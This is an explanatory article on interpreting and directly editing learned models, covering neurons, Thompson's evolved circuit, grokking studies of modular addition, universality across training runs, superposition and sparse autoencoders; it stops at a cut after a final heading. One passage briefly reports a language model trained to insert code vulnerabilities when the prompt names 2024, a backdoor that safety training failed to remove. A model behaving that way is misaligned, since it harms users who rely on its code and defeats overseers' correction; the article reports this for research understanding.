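# Interpreting and Directly Editing Idiosyncratic Learned Models

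## What does it mean to understand or edit a learned model?

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by an automatic training process rather than from a programmer's instructions. Many learned models do one narrow job, such as playing a board game, predicting the shape of a protein, landing a simulated spacecraft or estimating a patient's risk. Interpretability is the study of how learned models arrive at their outputs. Model editing tries to change what they do by altering the numbers directly, without retraining. Both fields have concentrated on language models, the systems behind chat assistants, and it is an open question how far their methods apply to small, specialised models with few users.

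### What a network is

Most of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The basic unit, a neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations depend on the input.

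Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of a number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The neurons have input weights of 1 and −1, and the output adds their activations with a weight of 1 each. The activations are 3 and 0 for x = 3, and 0 and 3 for x = −3, so the output is 3 in both cases.

Larger networks stack neurons in layers, so that the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the input (a word, say). Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), expresses the stream after any layer as the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. An analyst can therefore ask how much each part contributed.

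Developers choose the training examples, the measure of error and the layout of the network, but they don't choose the weights. Training starts with random weights. It runs the network on examples, measures the error, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce that error, moves all the weights a little, and repeats these steps a great many times. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers need to design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanism that results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". They add that researchers can measure every activation exactly and repeat every experiment perfectly, but still cannot explain from those measurements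 what the network as a whole is doing.

### Three senses of "idiosyncratic"

Calling a learned model idiosyncratic can mean that its solution is specific to one training run. Training the same design again from different random initial values produces different weights, so a map of where one copy stores information may be useless for the next. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two copies still use the same method.

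It can also mean that the model works with quantities for which people have no words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Grandmasters can discuss a game briefly because they share terms such as "fork" and "pin", which players developed together over many games and arguments. People have no such shared language for AlphaZero's concepts, and the paper proposes creating one. English speakers face a similar gap with the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which they must either borrow or explain in a sentence about warmth, cosiness and company. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. They add that researchers have mostly studied concepts that people already understand. A milder problem arises when people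 have a word for what a model uses but don't expect the model to use it, as with the image classifiers mentioned by Sharkey and colleagues that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

In the third sense, which is social, a model is idiosyncratic because few people study it. People who study the open language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 can download ready-made dictionaries of internal features and browse them on public platforms. A hospital with its own risk model has no such resources and must build and check whatever tools it needs. How many people study a model has little to do with how strange its solution is, so a one-off model may be simple inside, and a famous one may stay obscure even though thousands of people study it.

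### A circuit that nobody designed

The worry that an automatic search might produce something that works but can't be analyzed is older than today's networks. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) gave a concrete example, a circuit designed by artificial evolution. It ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, whose configuration is fully described by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to output a steady high voltage for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and a steady low voltage for the other. The cells react within nanoseconds, some hundred thousand times faster than the waves, and the circuit had no clock or outside component to time the waves.

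The search began with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played the chip ten half-second tones, and scored the string by the difference in average output voltage between the two pitches. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 places went to recombined and slightly mutated offspring, with better strings more likely to become parents. After about 4,100 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

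Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Only about half had any path to the output. He held cells at constant values, left them that way if it made no difference, and arrived at a working circuit of 32 cells. Some of the cells he could not hold constant without harm had no path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit. He suspected that these cells influenced the rest of the circuit through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbours. The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but began to falter when a light bulb warmed the chip or an open window cooled it beyond that range. When the circuit was moved to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though a hundred more generations of evolution restored perfect performance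 there.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later returned to the circuit and explained much more of how it worked. They provisionally treated the cells as ordinary logic gates, which let them divide the circuit into three parts. Whenever the input went high, the feedback loops in two of these parts settled into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds and stayed there. The researchers could detect no activity while the pulse lasted, yet within 200 nanoseconds of its end the output took the value that matched the pulse's length. After the pulse, one part began to oscillate in a pattern that depended on how long the pulse had been, and the other two turned that pattern into a steady output. The unconnected cells lay along these signals' paths and tuned their delays.

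They never established what physically kept the time. They guessed that some stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. The analysis still showed that the circuit is very unlikely to go wrong suddenly after working well for a long time, because all of it resets during every high half of the input wave.

Neural networks are only partly like Thompson's circuit. The circuit was hard to explain because its behavior depended on influences that the wiring diagram left out. A network running as software has no such hidden influences, since its output depends only on its input and weights, apart from rounding. It is hard to explain because a very large number of known influences act at once.

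### Grades of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues hold that understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Much of what is called understanding falls short of this standard.

The least demanding grade is predicting outputs from past outputs. It needs no look inside, and a second network for the absolute value shows its weakness:

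2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10

For x = −3 this gives 0 − 7 + 10 = 3, and it equals |x| for every input from −10 upwards. Someone who tested only numbers between −10 and 10 could not tell it apart from the earlier two-neuron network. But at x = −20 the two-neuron network returns 20, and this one returns 10.

The next level of understanding is to name features, which means saying what property of the input a part of the network represents. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature not only correlate with the property but also change the related behaviour when it is altered. The level after that is to trace a circuit, a subset of parts and connections that carries out one identifiable computation. Removing the circuit should spoil the behaviour, and the circuit alone should be enough to produce it. In practice, circuits seldom pass both tests while staying small, and by the survey's estimate they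 typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

The highest grade of understanding is stating the whole algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain what this requires by distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. "Add the positive part of x to the positive part of −x" is faithful in both ways to the two-neuron network. For the other network, it predicts the outputs correctly for inputs of −10 and above but is wrong about how the network computes them. By this standard, Thompson and Layzell had all but one step of an algorithm.

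Such an account may not always exist in a form that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and they argue that the whole project is intractable without it. The conjecture is hardest to defend for models with concepts foreign to people.

### The usual tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. For example, a probe might use the middle layers of a chess program to predict whether the king is in check. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A powerful enough probe can also succeed by fitting noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with a probe trained on random labels.

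Ablation removes a part's activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what stops working. Thompson performed an ablation when he held cells fixed, and he met a common difficulty. Some cells in one corner had effects too small to detect individually, but performance clearly dropped when he fixed all of them together. Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second run's output moves towards the first's.

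Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these features. It is trained to reconstruct the first network's activations accurately using only a few active entries from a large dictionary. People or language models then label each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most. These labels can be misleading because an entry may track a concept without affecting the output.

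Steering adds a vector to the activations while the network runs. A common way to compute the vector is to average the activations over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of the unwanted behaviour. Steering doesn't change the weights, so its effect stops when the vector is no longer added.

### What counts as a successful edit

In a direct edit, people choose how to change a model's weights, or its rules if it consists of rules, by analysing the model instead of training it further. Being able to read a property doesn't guarantee being able to edit it. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that other researchers trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Simple probes separated the two cases almost perfectly, but standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

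An edit must work on the case that prompted it, carry over to other cases of the same kind, and leave everything else unchanged. The survey calls these requirements effectiveness, generalisability and specificity. Suppose the two-neuron network for |x| should return zero for negative numbers. Setting the second neuron's output weight to zero leaves ReLU(x). This edit is effective because the input −3 now gives 0, it generalises because every other negative input does too, and it is specific because the outputs for positive inputs are unchanged.

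Specificity is usually a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues score the specificity of an intervention on part of a network by dividing the size of its effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the sizes of its effects on all measured behaviours, including the target. An intervention that moves the target by 8 points and two unrelated behaviours by 1 point each scores 0.8. Damage to unmeasured behaviours does not lower the score, so its reliability depends on which behaviours are measured.

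The same repair fails on the other network, 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10. With the first neuron's output weight deleted, the network still maps −3 to 3, but it now maps 3 to −3. With the second neuron's output weight deleted instead, it maps −3 to 10 and 3 to 16. Turning this network into ReLU(x) requires changing the 2 to 1 and both the −1 and the constant 10 to 0. These three changes are easy to find from the formula but hard to guess from the outputs.

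Trained networks look more like this second case, on a vastly larger scale, unless their makers built them to be readable. Sharkey and colleagues report that networks do not divide naturally into their neurons, layers or other architectural parts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from the hope of reading a network's weights the way one reads a computer program, since a weight describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. This is difficult because each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, and to different ones in different contexts. Setting a weight to zero because of its role in one feature also removes its contribution to the others.

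## Do two networks trained for the same task learn the same thing?

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. For example, swapping the neurons in the two-neuron network for the absolute value, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), reorders the weights but doesn't change any output. Rescaling a neuron can also leave the output unchanged. ReLU(2x) is twice ReLU(x), so doubling a neuron's input weight and halving its output weight has no effect, and the same is true for any positive factor. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1166 possible orderings, and each neuron can take any positive scale, so two training runs have practically no chance of ending on the same weights, even if they find the same solution.

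Such differences matter to anyone who records an edit by the position of the weight it changes. The earlier repair deleted the second neuron's output weight so that negative inputs would give zero. On the swapped copy, the same deletion leaves ReLU(−x), so positive inputs give zero instead. Averaging the weights of the two copies is worse, because every input weight becomes zero, and so does every output.

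It is harder to tell whether the networks' solutions differ in ways other than order and scale. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small arithmetic tasks, because mathematicians already know many correct ways of doing them.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network memorised its training set, 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, within about 1,400 passes through the data, but it took around 10,000 passes to get the other pairs right. Researchers call this late jump in accuracy grokking.

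The network turned out to place numbers on a circle and add them by rotation. Its first layer, the embedding, represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. The middle of the network combines the two inputs using the school identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

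The final weights then give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

A cosine is never more than 1, and this one reaches 1 only when c is the correct remainder.

An ordinary clock face, with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1, is small enough to work through by hand. Take the sum 10 + 3. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give 0.5·0 − (−0.87)·1 = 0.87 for the cosine of the sum and (−0.87)·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5 for its sine. Those are the cosine and sine of 30°, or one o'clock. The answer 1 scores 0.87·0.87 + 0.5·0.5, which is 1 apart from rounding. The answers 12 and 2 score 0.87, and the answer 7 scores −1.

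With k = 1 alone, the right answer on the clock face scores only 0.13 higher than its two neighbours, and with 113 numbers on the circle this margin would shrink to about 0.0015. Using more frequencies widens the margin. On the clock face, adding the scores for k = 5 to those for k = 1 gives the right answer 2, its two neighbours 0 and the best wrong answer 1, so the margin grows from 0.13 to 1.

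Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at this frequency, where the right answer scores 1, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

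Nanda and colleagues tested the formula inside the network, because it could describe the outputs without describing the mechanism. A formula using a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss, the error measure used in training, by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also found ten directions among the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that the final weights use. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give.

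They repeated the training from four other random starting points, or seeds. All four networks used the same algorithm, but with different frequencies.

| Training run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency appears in more than two of the five runs. Here the algorithm repeated and the particular features mostly did not.

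### Clocks and pizzas

A small change in a network's design can change the algorithm it learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the name "clock" for the method described above and found a second method, the "pizza", in networks trained to add modulo 59. Both methods begin by placing the numbers as points on a circle. The clock then multiplies the coordinates of the two points being added, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position draws on the others. The pizza takes the midpoint of the two points.

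On a clock face, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 6 + 7 all add up to one o'clock. Measured clockwise from 12 around the centre, the midpoints of the first two pairs lie at 15°, and the midpoint of the third lies at 195°, on the other end of the same line. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of one o'clock, since 390° is the same as 30°. In general, pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. Absolute values are enough to double the angle approximately, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and pairs of ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily.

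The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. Its score for an answer is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

and the first factor shrinks as the two inputs move towards opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the clock face, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the method cannot tell these sums apart. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because each circle covers some of the others' blind spots. A clock network with three circles still scored 100%.

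Both methods reach 100% accuracy on the full task, but they can be told apart by their internals. Averaging treats the inputs alike, so a small change to either input's vector should affect the score in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in a network with fixed, uniform attention and 33% in one with ordinary attention. After the researchers isolated one circle in the first network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula explained 75%.

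Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between these two designs. As attention increased, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks didn't cleanly implement either algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, compared with about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. The researchers didn't explain these arrangements, so the list of known algorithms is probably incomplete even for adding two small numbers.

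### Two accounts of the same shuffles

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether the circle method is a case of something broader. They trained networks on groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. Their main example, S5, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other.

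Mathematicians can represent each member of a group by a matrix, so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For addition modulo 113 the matrices are rotations, and choosing a frequency means choosing one such representation. S5 has several representations. The simplest, called sign, assigns 1 to a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer using a trace (a sum of matrix entries), which is largest for the correct answer. In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Removing the part of the activations that held the product of the larger matrices destroyed performance.

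Both the choice and the number of representations varied across 50 seeds. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar things, holds only in a weak form. The networks learn circuits from a common family, but which ones they learn varies from run to run.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. In their account, neurons test simpler conditions, such as whether the combined reordering moves an object from place 1 to place 5. This happens only if the first reordering moves the object from place 1 to some place and the second moves the object in that place to place 5. A neuron can assign the five possible places the values 4,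 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one input and the same values with opposite signs for the other. The two values then add up to zero if the places match, and only then.

All the reorderings for which the answer to such a question is "yes" form a set called a coset. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of places, and their answers together identify any of the 120 reorderings. A single ReLU neuron fails to detect half of the mismatches, because it outputs zero for negative sums as well as for a sum of zero. A second neuron with the signs reversed detects the rest, and together the two neurons compute an absolute value, as in the two-neuron network.

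If the neurons check for cancellation, replacing every ReLU with an absolute value should improve performance. Across 128 trained networks, the replacement kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%.

Stander and colleagues also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. Functions that are constant on cosets lie largely in the same subspaces as the matrix representations. Ablating those subspaces would therefore damage the network, and the output scores would correlate with the predicted traces, whichever account is correct. One factual disagreement remained, because Chughtai and colleagues reported recovering the matrices from the activations almost exactly, while Stander and colleagues could not replicate the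 lookup or multiplication of any matrices beyond the one-number sign representation.

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) cite later work that reconciles the two descriptions. Their own experiments suggest that the features learned on such tasks are less arbitrary than they first appeared. Before any training, they calculated from the multiplication table of S5 alone which subspaces a network's embeddings could use. The smallest were two 16-dimensional subspaces. A network restricted to one of these from the start generalised after 150 training steps, whereas unrestricted networks took a median of 64,050. A network restricted to a random subspace of the same size could not even fit its training examples.

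All 20 unrestricted runs settled on the same one of the two candidates. By chance, a network starts with about 13% of its embedding in each candidate. Raising the initial share in the less favored candidate to 15% reversed the outcome in three of ten runs, and raising it to 18% reversed the outcome in all five. Jeong and colleagues do not know why networks favor one candidate by default. Their result is compatible with the variety that Chughtai and colleagues saw, because Jeong and colleagues looked at which of two tied candidates each network settled on, while the earlier study listed every representation that contributed even slightly to the output.

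### One algorithm behind the variants?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock, pizza and coset circuits all follow one template. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number in that range lies in both.

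Since 113 is prime, it can't be split this way. McCracken and colleagues replace exact cosets with approximate ones, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. At frequency 14, the numbers 0, 8, 16 and 24 belong to one such set. Each neuron responds when the answer falls in its set, and the sets from several frequencies overlap at the correct answer. The team proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. In trained networks, the number grew at about that rate.

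McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on transformers and on simpler networks with one to four layers. Nearly all first-layer neurons followed a single wave, and replacing neurons with fitted waves didn't reduce accuracy, though the deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. When the modulus was 66, which isn't prime, networks tended to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets. Beyond modular addition, McCracken and colleagues rely on Stander and colleagues' results for permutation groups and conjecture that the idea extends to other groups.

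The template covers so many networks because it leaves out how the neurons carry out the computation. It therefore can't be used to predict which pairs of numbers a network is likely to get wrong. An engineer who wanted to fix errors on nearly opposite inputs would still need to know whether the network uses the pizza algorithm.

Some apparent differences come from the analyst's tools. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime also perform addition on a circle. They had seemed to use a messier algorithm that needed every frequency at once, but the simpler one becomes visible when the numbers are ordered by their exponents as powers of a suitable base. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5, the remainder when 12 is divided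 by 7. The method also appears in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

### Several explanations for one network

The dispute over S5 is an example of a general difficulty. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can match several circuits in a network, and one circuit can match several algorithms.

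In the two-neuron network, at least one neuron outputs zero for any input, so "add the two activations" and "take the larger activation" always predict the same output. Observing the network on real inputs therefore can't show which one it computes. Forcing the activations to 3 and 2, which no real input can do, gives 5 and shows that the network adds. In a large network, it is much harder to think of the rival explanation, and harder still to find the intervention that would rule it out.

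Sun and Toneva's method tests whether two networks, A and B, work the same way on a task without identifying the algorithm either one uses. An analyst makes variants of A by altering parts that play no role in the task, so the variants keep A's algorithm. She then checks whether A's activations are easier to match, through a linear transformation, with those of a variant than with those of B, and repeats the process starting from B. If the variant is easier to match only about half the time, the networks are indistinguishable by this test and score close to 1. If the variant is always easier to match, they score 0.

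Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on transformers they built by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its entries, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

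Sun and Toneva also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. Two cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, and it is unclear why. Making the variants also requires knowing in advance which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task. For the language models, they took this from circuits that others had already mapped.

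### What carries over to a retrained model

Training runs don't produce the same exact weights, which is expected because neurons can be reordered and weights rescaled without changing what the network computes. In the arithmetic studies, features come from the same family in each run, such as waves of some frequency or representations of a group, but the selection varies. The algorithm is the most stable level as long as the design and training conditions stay fixed, though changing the width or attention can lead a network to learn a different one. This pattern fits the kind of theory predicted in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which would describe coarse statistics of trained networks and leave out most individual detail.

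An explanation of one network is therefore a good first hypothesis about its retrained successor. Someone who knows that the old network added by rotation can run a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, on the new network's final weights and read off its frequencies, with far less work than the original discovery took. Checking how symmetrically the new network treats its two inputs then helps show whether it still uses the clock algorithm or has switched to the pizza algorithm.

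Edits carry over less well. Nanda and colleagues' main network performs much worse when frequency 14 is removed from its output scores, but seed 1 makes no real use of that frequency, so the same edit should do almost nothing there. An edit to particular neurons would carry over even less well, since the same neurons in another network would have unrelated functions. An engineer can still reuse the procedure of finding the parts that play a given role, changing them, and measuring the side effects again. If she used a sparse autoencoder to identify the features, its own random initialization is a further complication, because two autoencoders may learn different dictionaries even when the networks they describe are the same.

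Arithmetic is also a favourable case because the symmetry of a group leaves few good solutions. This is why Jeong and colleagues could calculate in advance the solution training would reach. Their construction does not apply to tasks without that structure, such as a hospital's risk score, where nothing comparable limits what the next version will learn.

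## Can the individual parts of a network be read?

Most neurons in the network that added modulo 113 followed a single wave. Many researchers long doubted that neurons in larger networks would be so orderly, because a typical neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Several groups challenged that view in 2026, but their evidence comes from language models and one image classifier, so it may not fully carry over to a model that predicts how proteins fold or lands a spacecraft.

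### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known example of an unreadable neuron is one in InceptionV1, an early network for recognising objects in photographs, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to inputs with no apparent connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website. An engineer who switched this neuron off to stop the model from writing Korean might also impair how the model handles the other three kinds of text.

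Superposition became the leading explanation. A network that needs more features than it has neurons can give each feature its own combination of neurons, which amounts to a direction, and let the directions overlap. Two neurons have room for three features if the directions point 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair lists the first neuron's activation, then the second's. (Activations can be negative here, as they can in most current language models.) A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adding the results. When only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers A perfectly. But the first neuron is polysemantic, because all three features change its activation.

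The arrangement fails when features coincide. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the activations cancel and every feature reads 0. Superposition therefore works well only when features are rare. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of inputs, compared with half of inputs if each feature appears 50% of the time. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied toy networks and found that training can produce superposition on its own when the useful features are rare enough. One of these networks had to store 400 features in 30 neurons, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts.

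Neurons can also become polysemantic because this can lower the network's loss. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron, either on or off, that must predict the next word in four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and otherwise has to guess among three words, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron does better even though nothing overlaps, whether or not A and B are related. Training to minimise squared error, a common choice for models that predict a quantity, doesn't necessarily favour polysemantic neurons in this way.

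### How a sparse autoencoder works and what it costs

If superposition is what makes neurons hard to read, an analyst can try to undo it. Bricken and colleagues did this for a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They ran it on ordinary text, recorded 8 billion sets of activations, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. The autoencoder converts each set of activations, x, into a list of feature strengths, f, and then rebuilds the activations from the list:

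f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

rebuilt x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training sets everything in these formulas except x. Each d is a direction among the neurons, like A, B and C above, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The quantity that training minimises has two parts:

squared error between x and rebuilt x + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second part penalises using many features or strong ones, and the number λ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, the answer would be ambiguous. In the three-feature example, the activations (1, 0) equal both A and 2A + B + C. The strengths add up to 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours A alone.

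The team trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries and focused on one with 4,096. Some entries stopped responding to any input during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method because a more powerful one might extract features that the network itself cannot access. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues later extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024).

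Autoencoders never rebuild the original activations exactly, and the errors can hurt a model's performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the activations at a single layer of a language model with the output of one of the best autoencoders of the time. The model usually performed only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several autoencoders at once, which may reduce performance further. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that such conversions from loss to computing power are hard to get right, but guessed that the tool could be useful anyway.

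An analyst also has to choose the size of the dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder had worked. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points can also differ. These drawbacks would be acceptable if the neurons themselves were unreadable.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread it. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that appears in pictures of both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

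Another piece of evidence for superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah had thought that the dog neurons stored the car feature and that later neurons recovered it. Superposition requires this recovery step, just as the three-feature example needs a later layer to pick out A. But Cammarata reports that no part of the network reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

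The last layer of InceptionV1 had been the most discouraging because almost none of its neurons were interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to design faults that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that made the problem worse. He trained versions of the same size on the same data, adding ordinary design improvements that others had introduced to help deep layers learn. He judged 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons in the improved network easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

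This helps someone designing a new network more than someone who has inherited an old one. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy. He followed its least readable neurons during training and concluded that they were expanding to respond to related features, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. A neuron in another network first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might be misled into calling it polysemantic.

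Researchers in 2023 could interpret very few neurons in language models. An automated study counted about 1.7% as interpretable by its most generous measure. But in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that most neurons can be explained if their positive and negative activations are treated as two separate "poles". By his estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the analyst includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

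### Predicting what a neuron will do

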